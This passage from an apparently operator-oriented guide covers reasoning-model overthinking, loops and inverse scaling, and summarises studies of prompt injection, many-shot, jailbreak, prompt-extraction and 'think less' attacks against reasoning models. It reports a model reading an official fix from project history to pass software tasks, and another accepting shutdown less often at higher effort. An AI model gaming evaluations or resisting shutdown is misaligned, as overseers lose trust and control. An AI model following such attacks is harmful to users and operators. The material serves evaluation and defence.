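| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 times | 55.7% |
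| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 times | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 times | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | none | 46.9% |

The reasoning models wrote much more, and two of the three recognised the problem less often than GPT-4o did. The effect doesn't depend on difficult arithmetic. When asked to evaluate 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b), DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens and declined only 6% of the time.

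The models usually wrote early in their traces that the problem might be unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% of its traces on the incomplete arithmetic problems, first raising the doubt at about the second step on average. It then kept reasoning, rereading the question and trying assumptions about what the user meant. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" appeared about ten times as often in these traces as in its traces on complete problems.

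The paired problems differ only in the missing number, so the comparison shows that its absence causes the extra reasoning. It doesn't show why models fail to act on their early doubts. Fan and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards right answers without limiting length. In related work, Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline questions they can't answer.

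A model can also acquire this behaviour by training on another model's responses. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas. It then wrote longer answers to complete and incomplete arithmetic problems and declined to answer less often. A company that trains a small model on a larger one's traces should therefore check those traces for long responses to unanswerable questions.

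Contradictions can have a similar effect. In another test, Fan and colleagues attached questions to the wrong stories, for example following a story about biscuits with a question about how many pencils someone had. Reasoning models recognised these mismatches more often, but still wrote several times as much as the other models. Attackers exploit the same weakness by planting contradictions or puzzles in material that a model reads.

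All the models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. An operator can easily repeat the experiment by removing one necessary fact from each of 50 ordinary requests and comparing token counts with and without it. In a readable trace, the typical sign is an early remark that something is missing, followed by a series of assumptions and returns to the question.

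### Overthinking and unbounded drift

The causes described so far mostly produce overthinking. In unbounded drift, the model is no longer heading toward a stop. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), a survey, distinguishes the two by whether the text is still working on the original task and whether generation is still heading for a normal ending.

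A model that solves an equation, checks the result by two other methods and then answers passes both tests, even if the second check was unnecessary. A model that repeats "let me check the equation again" until it reaches its token limit fails the second test because, although it may still be writing about the equation, it is no longer getting closer to an answer. Length alone can't distinguish these cases, because a difficult proof may take more tokens than a short loop. A trace can also change from one kind to the other, in which case the survey classifies it by whatever is mainly keeping it going.

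The remedy depends on whether the model is overthinking or drifting. Stopping an overthinking model early can save tokens and still produce a usable answer. A drifting model may have no answer, and a higher token limit may only make it use more tokens before it fails.

Overthinking can lead to drift. When Dang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model counted letters, it began repeating itself word for word on 6.6% of questions where its last number was far from its first guess, and on 2.8% of the others. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the experiment in which deleting the question stopped the repetition in some traces.

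### How loops start

Loops tend to begin when a model can't find a productive next step. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute this to imperfect learning. The right next step in a problem may be hard to recognise, while a safe but useless one, such as restating a known fact, is easy to learn. The model then divides the hard step's probability among several candidates, while the easy step keeps all of its own.

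If the training examples take the easy step with probability p, and the model can't tell the right step from n − 1 alternatives, it learns these probabilities:

easy step: p
each candidate for the hard step: (1 − p) / n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the examples make progress 70% of the time, but the model splits that 70% evenly among five candidates, giving each 14%. The easy but useless step, at 30%, is therefore the most probable single choice. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable option, so the model takes the useless step every time. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on an artificial path-finding task with these proportions. The models looped heavily at low temperature and much less at higher temperatures.

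Real models show a similar pattern. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated the same 30-gram (30 consecutive pieces of text) at least 20 times. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30% of its attempts at AIME problems, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that produced its training traces, looped on 4%. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. In one case, the researchers gave QwQ-32B the small model's trace up to the start of its final loop, and QwQ-32B continued without looping.

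Raising the temperature makes loops less frequent, but it doesn't teach the model the right step. At high temperatures the small models still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 700 problems that provoke loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, but on only 6.7% of the 2025 AIME problems. An operator who tests only on standard mathematics problems could therefore miss a serious tendency to loop. Two commercial models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on about 5% of the 700 problems with reasoning switched on.

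Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. Numerical loops occur in all kinds of language models and persist even at a temperature of 1. Statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. Qwen3-8B had them on 10.4% of the problems, compared with 1.7% for its base version, which hasn't had reasoning training.

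Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less within each family, while Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and looping overall. These results can both be true, because the trend in Duan and colleagues' data varied by model family. Looping fell with size among the distilled Qwen models, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but stayed near 30% across three sizes of Qwen3.

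### How loops sustain themselves

Once a model begins to repeat itself, each repetition makes the next more probable. A passage that has already appeared several times is strong evidence about what comes next. Duan and colleagues followed this process in statement loops:

1. The model reaches an impasse, and words such as "but" and "wait" become frequent.
2. Its sentences begin to repeat the same few ideas in different words.
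3. The wording itself starts to repeat, and the model becomes nearly certain of each next token.
4. Its attention falls mainly on the very beginning of the text and on the latest tokens. The latest tokens are now copies of one another, so they encourage another copy.

By this stage the model's internal activity barely changes between repetitions. Even a simple classifier could tell looping text from normal reasoning with more than 99% accuracy. The second step is the most useful to an operator, because a filter that looks for identical text will miss it. A check that compares the meaning of successive passages could detect the loop earlier.

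Much of the evidence for this account is observational. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping samples with 50 normal ones and found that attention to reflective words peaked just before repetition began, but an impasse in the reasoning could cause both the peak and the repetition. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for causation. They found abnormal attention before repetition started, then adjusted it during generation to resemble the pattern in normal traces. This lowered loop rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and had little effect on ordinary requests. Abnormal attention therefore helps to cause loops, though correcting it didn't prevent them all.

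### Reflective phrases as warning signs

Searching traces for phrases that suggest trouble can mislead an operator. Lee, Dai and colleagues found that phrases announcing a change of approach, such as "let me try another way" or "alternatively", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones. But this correlation is based on raw counts, and incorrect traces are usually longer, so they contain more of most phrases. Changing approach can also be a reasonable response to a hard problem.

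Lee, Dai and colleagues compared correct and incorrect traces of similar length, using 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared about once every 200 words whether the answer was right or wrong. Recalculating the same number was a better sign of a wrong answer. Among the shortest fifth of traces, it occurred three times as often in incorrect ones, and the difference persisted in all but the longest fifth. The comparison doesn't separate easy problems from hard ones, so recalculation may be a symptom of difficulty instead of a cause of error.

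Reflection can also be useful. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO reduced changes of approach by 41% but increased phrases that point out a contradiction by 13%. Average accuracy rose, while response length hardly changed. Suppressing every reflective phrase could therefore remove the checks that catch mistakes.

### Testing for causes without a trace

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can't search the raw trace, but they can change a request and see how the number of reasoning tokens responds:

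| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | Add the missing fact and run the request again | Token use falls sharply |
| Conflict with a first guess | Collect several answers with reasoning off, if the model allows it, and compare them with the reasoned answer | Traces are longer where the answers disagree |
| Training that favours long wrong answers | Run each question many times and grade the results | Wrong attempts are much longer than right ones to the same question |
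| Unbounded drift | Raise the token limit on requests that ended without an answer | Most still reach the limit without answering |

Each test needs repeated runs to average out chance differences in length. Adding a missing fact gives the clearest result because the operator changes the suspected cause directly. Comparing guesses, or comparing right and wrong attempts, can only show a correlation. If a request still has no answer at a higher limit, the model may be looping or the problem may be very hard, and the operator can't tell which from the token count.

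## Checking whether extra reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning usually makes answers more accurate, but on some tasks it makes them worse, an effect researchers call inverse scaling. A model that has found the right answer may abandon it while checking its work. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to use irrelevant material or replace a sensible assumption with a misleading pattern.

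A simple calculation shows why rechecking can help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose each check corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability s. Over many checks, accuracy moves towards

c / (c + s)

With c = 4% and s = 1%, that level is 80%. Ten checks would raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 56%, but lower it from 98% to 91%. Real rates vary by question, but inverse scaling is most likely on easy questions that contain something misleading, because accuracy starts high and has more room to fall than to rise.

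### The 2025 experiments

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks of this kind and tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The tasks came in three families:

- **Counting with distractors.** A prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant passages and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. There were 2,500 questions with mathematical distractors and 2,500 with Python code.
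- **Predicting grades.** The model estimates a student's grade from facts such as study time, sleep and stress. The researchers used 500 students and gave the model 0, 8 or 16 solved examples.
- **Logic puzzles.** The model works out who has which attribute from a list of clues. The set had 200 puzzles, and the largest needed about 6,400 tokens, well within the limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens.

Gema and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they gave Claude and the open models a token budget, with an instruction in capitals to use all of it, and set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high reasoning effort. In the natural setup, they didn't mention a budget. They collected five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy at each rank.

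On the counting questions with mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to about 85–90% with more in both setups. With code distractors, it fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five mathematical distractors, but only in the natural setup. In the traces, models consider the simple answer, then return to the distractors.

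Familiar wording could also mislead models. In another 812 questions, the researchers made trivial problems resemble famous paradoxes. In one, they gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

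In the grades task, study time predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models solved examples made all of them more accurate, and longer reasoning no longer worsened the predictions of any model except o3-mini. The researchers didn't try solved examples on the counting questions or logic puzzles, so it's unclear whether they would help there.

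The table shows how many of the nine models got better or worse with longer reasoning. A change counts if it exceeded 2 percentage points, or 0.05 in the average error for grades, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

| Task | Controlled setup | Natural setup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, mathematical distractors | 3 worse, 3 better, 3 unclear or flat | 7 worse, 2 flat |
| Counting, code distractors | 3 worse, 3 better, 3 unclear or flat | 2 worse, 7 unclear or flat |
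| Grades, no solved examples | 4 worse, 1 better, 4 unclear | 2 worse, 7 unclear or flat |
| Logic puzzles | 4 better, 5 unclear | 9 worse |

On many other tasks, extra reasoning did no harm. Accuracy stayed about the same on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including one with easy distractors, though the reasoning traces there were under 1,000 tokens. It mostly held steady or rose on nine tasks where earlier research had found that larger models did worse than smaller ones. Distractors about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered counting accuracy by 2 points at most. Irrelevant text therefore seems to lower accuracy most when it gives the model something to calculate or run.

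Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of questions on safety-related attitudes. Most showed little change with longer reasoning, but in one, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. Testers who check a model's behaviour at only one effort level could miss a change like this.

### Whether length causes the errors

The natural setup can't show that length causes errors. Comparing responses to the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but a response may still be long because the model made an early mistake and kept trying to fix it. Long responses would then be less accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm or corrected some of the errors. This could explain DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%.

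The controlled setup avoids the problem because the researchers chose the budget before the model started. An attempt that went wrong and became long still counted towards the average for its assigned budget. However, the instruction changed along with the length. Telling a model to use every token may encourage it to reason about the distractors, and the condition without reasoning used a different prompt. The experiment therefore measures the effect of asking for more reasoning, which may differ from the effect of length alone.

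In a third setup, Gema and colleagues gave models a budget but told them that they didn't have to use it all. The Claude models still became less accurate on the counting questions with mathematical distractors. The declines were smaller than before for Claude Opus 4 with code distractors, and for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on grades. The demand to use every token therefore probably caused only part of the harm.

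The evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is strongest for the Claude models on mathematical distractors, because accuracy fell in all three setups. It is much weaker for the logic puzzles, where longer responses were less accurate in all nine models, but assigning a larger budget improved accuracy in four and clearly reduced it in none. The models may simply have produced longer responses when they were already having difficulty. Gema and colleagues suggest instead that an explicit budget discourages aimless exploration. Either way, an operator can't conclude that shortening traces would improve accuracy just because long ones are often wrong.

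### Right answers lost during reasoning

Caldarella and colleagues looked for damage within individual traces by making the model give a trial answer after every step. They call it harmful overthinking when a trial answer is correct but the final answer is wrong. Their main tests used images, but they also tested two language models on text questions:

| Model and questions | Right without reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Right at some point | Right, then lost |
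| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3, GPQA (science) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Full reasoning was far more accurate than no reasoning in every row, even though many traces reached a right answer and later lost it. The last column probably overstates this loss, because one lucky trial answer is enough for a trace to be counted. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged 372 steps, which gave them hundreds of chances to produce a lucky answer.

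Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck isn't the main explanation. In their image tests, models lost right answers in 24% of solved free-form questions and 11% of solved multiple-choice questions. If luck were the main explanation, the multiple-choice rate should be higher, because lucky guesses should be more common there. This is reasonable evidence against pure luck, although the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty and trace length.

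Guan and colleagues reduce the noise by collecting 16 trial answers at each cut. On average, final accuracy was 9.0 percentage points below the accuracy at the best point in each trace. With four trial answers per cut, the gap was 11.1 points, so some of the apparent loss is noise.

The amount of wasted reasoning was also a poor predictor of how far accuracy fell. MATH500 had the highest redundant share of the four tasks, but its final accuracy was only 1.8 points below its peak. On GPQA, where a smaller share of the reasoning was redundant, the gap was 17.0 points. An operator who has measured waste therefore still needs to check separately whether extra reasoning lowers accuracy.

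Cutting verbosity didn't reliably prevent the loss of right answers. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping the image models once their trial answer had stayed the same for several steps:

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Accuracy | Questions where a right answer was lost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| None | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

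Stopping early can increase the loss because some traces go from right to wrong and back to right, and the rule may stop them while they are wrong.

A comparison of two trained models was more promising. DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between short and long reasoning, used about half as many steps as VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged reasoning. The two were almost equally accurate, and DualMind-VLM reached a right answer and then lost it on 8.6% of all questions, compared with 11.1% for VL-Rethinker. But their training differed in other ways, and a model that takes fewer steps has fewer chances to reach a right trial answer by luck and then lose it.

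### Gains on hard problems and results from 2026

These losses are small compared with the gains from reasoning on hard problems. In tests by Guan and colleagues, full reasoning doubled average accuracy, to 72%. They also calculated the best accuracy possible if the answer key were used to choose between full reasoning and no reasoning for each question. It was only about 73%, so very few questions in these tests would have gone better without reasoning.

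Newer models show similar gains. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on the same tasks at several effort levels. Here are five of them at low effort and at the highest level tested:

| Model | AIME 2026, low | AIME 2026, highest | GPQA, low | GPQA, highest |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% | 99.7% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
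| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7% | 96.7% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% | 97.3% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 94.3% |
| Inkling | 77.7% | 94.3% | 65.3% | 87.9% |

Of the eight models, only DeepSeek V4 Flash scored lower on AIME at its highest reasoning level than at its lowest. Its score fell from 96.3% to 95.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Results on longer tasks were less consistent. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6-sol from high to xhigh effort led it to solve five tasks it had previously failed and fail eight it had previously solved. This is weak evidence of harm, because a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. When Sun and colleagues ran another set of programming tasks four times, they found reversals like these about as often as expected by chance.

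Some apparent gains were also misleading. On 44 software repair tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh. But the files included the project's history, which could reveal the official fix. The model read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels.

Other 2026 studies found that the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the task and the model. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy on the largest logic problems rose from 64.5% at low reasoning effort to 94.0% at high. On equivalent versions of the same problems, it rose only from 53.0% to 65.0%.

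Where models were already accurate, extra effort changed little. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well models identify which meaning a word has in a text. More effort raised GPT-5.5 from 95.0% to 95.6% and lowered Grok 4.3 from 93.1% to 92.9%, while the weaker GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports a large gain for GPT-5.2, but lower scores for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at some higher effort settings.

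Extra reasoning can also fail to help because the model lacks the information it needs. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), models had to find details in images. GPT-5.5 improved only from 2.4% to 10.6% at nearly 100 times the cost per question, and Claude Fable 5 did not improve at 31 times the cost.

These studies show that higher effort often helps on hard problems, and that an occasional drop between two settings is weak evidence of inverse scaling. None of them repeated Gema and colleagues' tasks, so they don't show whether current models still make the same mistakes on the counting questions.

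### Counting changes in both directions

An operator can test for harm without reading any traces, by running the same questions at several effort levels:

1. Collect questions with known answers from real requests. Include easy ones, since a model can't lose answers it never gets right, and some with irrelevant material.
2. Run every question several times at each level, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.
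3. For each pair of levels, count the answers that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Count responses cut off by the token limit separately.
4. Compare repeated runs at the same level to see how many changes occur by chance.

The last step is essential because answers vary between runs. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p at low effort and q at high effort, the expected rates for a pair of runs are

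right to wrong: p × (1 − q)
wrong to right: (1 − p) × q

The second rate minus the first is q − p, the change in accuracy. If p and q are both 90%, effort has no effect, but 9% of pairs will still go from right to wrong and another 9% from wrong to right.

Separate counts for different kinds of request can reveal harm that the total hides. Here is an invented example with one run of each question at each level:

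| Requests | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 400 ordinary requests | 8 | 42 | +34 |
| 100 with irrelevant documents | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| All 500 | 20 | 45 | +25 |

At the higher reasoning level, overall accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, but accuracy on requests with irrelevant documents falls by 9 points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. An operator who checks many groups will find some splits like this by luck, so the result needs confirming on new questions.

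If the drop persists, the operator can remove the irrelevant documents and run both effort levels again. If higher effort no longer lowers accuracy, the documents contributed to the drop, and filtering them out may work better than reducing effort for every request. For prediction tasks, the operator can also test adding solved examples. Gema and colleagues' questions are public and newer models may have trained on them, so it is safer to write new ones.

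## Testing whether more reasoning protects against manipulation

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that an instruction came from a stranger's web page, or that a politely worded request breaks a rule. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI published evidence that extra reasoning makes models harder to manipulate. If that is true in general, operators can improve security by raising the effort level, but they lose some protection if they cut reasoning to save money.

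The claim depends on four premises:

- The model has clear rules about which instructions to follow and what to refuse.
- The extra reasoning goes into applying those rules.
- An attacker can't change how much the model reasons.
- An attacker can't read the reasoning trace or cause actions from within it.

All four hold in some settings and fail in others.

### Tasks with clear rules

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the behaviour they want. They didn't train the models to resist these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

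Most of the tasks had one right answer and an explicit rule. In the mathematics tests, the prompt told the model to ignore everything inside a marked section and solve the problem outside it. The attacker controlled the marked section and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer or multiply it by seven. In a browsing test, the model had to answer a factual question from a web page. The researchers had planted instructions in the page to output a particular word instead.

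One method, the many-shot attack, fills the attacker's part of the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. On the mathematics tasks, longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In the browsing test, the success rate reached zero in most settings.

Zaremba and colleagues also gave one attacker the unrealistic ability to directly control the numbers that represent its text inside the model and tune them using the model's own parameters. More reasoning helped against this attack on nearly all tasks, but an attacker who controlled enough of these numbers still succeeded often at the highest reasoning levels tested.

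More reasoning didn't always lower the success rate at first. The attack that asked for seven times the right answer failed when the model reasoned very little, probably because the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. With a little more reasoning the attack succeeded more often, and with further reasoning it failed. An operator who compares two low settings could therefore see extra reasoning make a model less safe, even if a much higher setting would make it safer.

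Smaller open models show a similar benefit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its budget, the researchers ended its reasoning and made it answer. If it stopped earlier, they prompted it to continue.

The prompt injection test used 500 requests, each with a main task and some data that had an unrelated question hidden in it. The prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden question about 35% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000.

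That is a large improvement, but the model still followed one planted instruction in four, and the planted instructions were simple, harmless questions that nobody had refined to get past it. The improvement is also larger than an operator could expect in practice, because it is measured from a limit of 100 tokens, which few operators would choose. That limit cuts a trace off after about a paragraph, probably before the model has finished restating its instructions.

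Wu and colleagues found a smaller gain on prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal confidential text from its instructions. QwQ-32B protected a secret phrase about 60% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 80% with the largest. Here too, the prompt explicitly stated the rule.

### Rules open to interpretation

More reasoning helped much less when the rules were unclear. In one test, Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacker, also a reasoning model, a forbidden topic and up to 25 attempts to get relevant information from the target model by asking any question. The attacker learned from each failure and usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned.

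The attacker often began by removing any sign of bad intent and asking for general information on the topic. The grading software counted this as a successful attack if the information was relevant to the original request. But many facts have both harmful and harmless uses, so the answer may not have broken OpenAI's policy. Some of the counted successes were therefore disagreements about what the policy forbids, which the model couldn't settle by reasoning for longer.

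More reasoning did help in another test that used the same kinds of forbidden question. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 questions that clearly violated OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. They scored each model on its worst 10% of responses to each question, and the scores improved almost steadily as the models reasoned more. So extra reasoning helped the models recognise a forbidden question that had been reworded, but it didn't help when an attacker could replace the question with one that the rules arguably allowed.

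Wu and colleagues found the same split. On 450 harmful requests in 45 categories, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every reasoning budget. They also suggest that ambiguity explains why extra reasoning made so little difference.

The OpenAI paper acknowledges this limit and lists four things a model needs to respond safely: a way to tell instructions from data, rules that cover the case, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to apply them to unfamiliar inputs. The experiments show that reasoning helps with the last. The paper compares the rules to a country's laws and the model to a judge, who may make better decisions with more time but can't fix a badly written law. An operator whose model answers borderline requests inconsistently will therefore probably gain more from rewriting the instructions than from raising the effort level.

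### How much protection human testers found

Zaremba and colleagues asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. The testers faced the levels in random order and didn't know which one they were attacking. They tried to obtain erotic content, extremist content, help with illicit behaviour or content about self-harm, and continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels.

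| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between were almost the same. The averages are uncertain because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt within a level had the same independent chance of success, the gap between the lowest and highest levels would be a little over twice its standard error, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

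Doubling the attacker's work is a modest defence against someone who can keep trying. An average of 11.0 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 9.1% per attempt, and 22.6 to about 4.4%. On the same assumption of equal, independent chances, these rates give the following odds that an attacker succeeds at least once:

| Attempts | Lowest level | Highest level |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 9% | 4% |
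| 10 | 61% | 36% |
| 50 | 99% | 90% |

Reusing prompts may have overstated the benefit of reasoning. The researchers tested the lowest reasoning level only with prompts that had worked against a higher level, and the highest level only with prompts that had worked against a lower one. If higher levels take stronger prompts to manipulate, the lowest level was tested with the strongest set and the highest with the weakest. A fairer comparison would use the same prompts at every level.

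### Whether the reasoning goes into applying the rules

A higher setting lets a model reason more, but the model may use the extra reasoning for something else. Zaremba and colleagues found that a model sometimes reasoned far longer than was typical for a task's difficulty and seemed stuck in unproductive loops. They call this nerd sniping, after the joke that an interesting problem can make a clever person stop whatever they are doing. They warn that attackers could provoke it deliberately, both to distract a model from its rules and to raise costs. Other researchers have since tested attacks meant to raise costs in detail.

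To see whether these long traces were less safe, they compared attacks made at the same requested level of reasoning. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the trace was among the longest 5% than when it was of median length. This seems to contradict their main finding, that more reasoning makes attacks fail more often.

The two results can both be true, because some attacks are harder to resist than others. Suppose that 90% of attacks are crude, lead to traces of about 1,000 tokens and succeed 2% of the time. The other 10% are subtle, lead to traces of about 4,000 tokens and succeed 20% of the time. The longest traces all come from subtle attacks, so attacks succeed ten times as often in them as in traces of median length. If doubling the reasoning halves both success rates, to 1% and 10%, the model resists both kinds of attack better than before, but attacks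 still succeed ten times as often in the longest traces as in those of median length.

The correlation therefore doesn't show that length caused the failures. A persuasive attack could have both lengthened the reasoning, by introducing a conflict for the model to work through, and caused the failure. The natural setup in Gema and colleagues' tests of accuracy had the same problem. To test for causation, researchers would have to run the same attacks, randomly stop some traces early and extend others, and compare the results. Until someone does this, an unusually long trace is a good reason to look at a request, but it is weak evidence that a shorter trace would have been safe.

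Researchers have found that long reasoning about harmless topics can weaken a model's refusals, so a long reasoning trace doesn't guarantee that the model considered its rules.

Extra reasoning can also fail because the model has misread the input. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studied images with small changes that people barely notice but that make a model misidentify their contents. OpenAI's researchers had earlier tested such images on a version of o1 that accepts pictures. Increasing reasoning from the starting level to the highest level tested reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

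McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation adds more protection when the attacked input resembles something from the model's training. A model that has learned to see through altered images can apply its rules to them. One that hasn't will apply the same rules to a mistaken description. They tested this on 200 altered images by asking models to answer immediately or to reason step by step first:

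| Model | Training on altered images | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two largest models chose from 1,000 possible labels and the others from 30, so the two groups' scores aren't comparable. McDonald and colleagues count only the gains of the two specially trained models as statistically significant, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. LLaVA-v1.5 gained 13 correct answers out of 200, while the trained versions gained 19 and 22, and the differences between those gains are small enough that they could be luck. The hypothesis gets better support from the 90-billion-parameter model, which barely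 improved, because this shows that size alone doesn't produce the benefit.

Their other experiments show a larger difference. In one, an attacker with full access to the model adjusted an image step by step until the model misdescribed an object. LLaVA-v1.5 made the error after an average of 6.2 steps with no warning in the prompt, and after 7.4 steps when the prompt repeated a warning five times. For the extensively trained model, the average rose from 25.4 steps to 63.2. This shows that a trained model makes better use of an explicit rule, but the extra computation came from a longer prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure reasoning itself.

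McDonald and colleagues also tested a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 with 20 billion parameters. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens significantly improved its accuracy on altered images only after the researchers retrained the part that processes images. In one example, both versions had to identify a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up 28 times in the retrained version's reasoning trace but only four times in that of the original, which concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

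This evidence comes mostly from small models and altered images, so it may not apply to text attacks on the leading commercial models. But it suggests that operators should use reasoning in addition to training against attacks, because a model with little resistance of its own may gain little from a higher effort level.

### Attackers who shorten the reasoning

If a model is easier to mislead when it reasons less, an attacker can try to mislead it with an input that makes it reason less than usual. Zaremba and colleagues introduced this as the "think less" attack. The effort setting doesn't prevent it, because the model still controls how much it writes.

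The researchers built their think-less attack around a prompt that human testers had found. They added the prompt to a many-shot attack with 64 examples, enough to mislead the models when they reasoned very little, and compared the result with an ordinary many-shot attack. The think-less attack was much more successful than the ordinary one against o1-mini. The added prompt made less difference against o1-preview, although the researchers note that another wording might have worked better.

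The attack shortened o1-mini's reasoning much more than o1-preview's, and it also misled o1-mini more often. This supports the idea that shorter reasoning made the attack more successful, but a comparison of two models can't confirm it. The added text may have been more persuasive to o1-mini for other reasons. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by forcing a minimum amount of reasoning and checking whether the added text still helped the attacker.

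Zaremba and colleagues also considered whether their other attacks had worked by shortening the models' reasoning. In most cases, those attacks hardly changed how much the models reasoned, and some led to longer traces. So an attack can succeed by shortening reasoning, but most of the attacks in the study succeeded without doing so.

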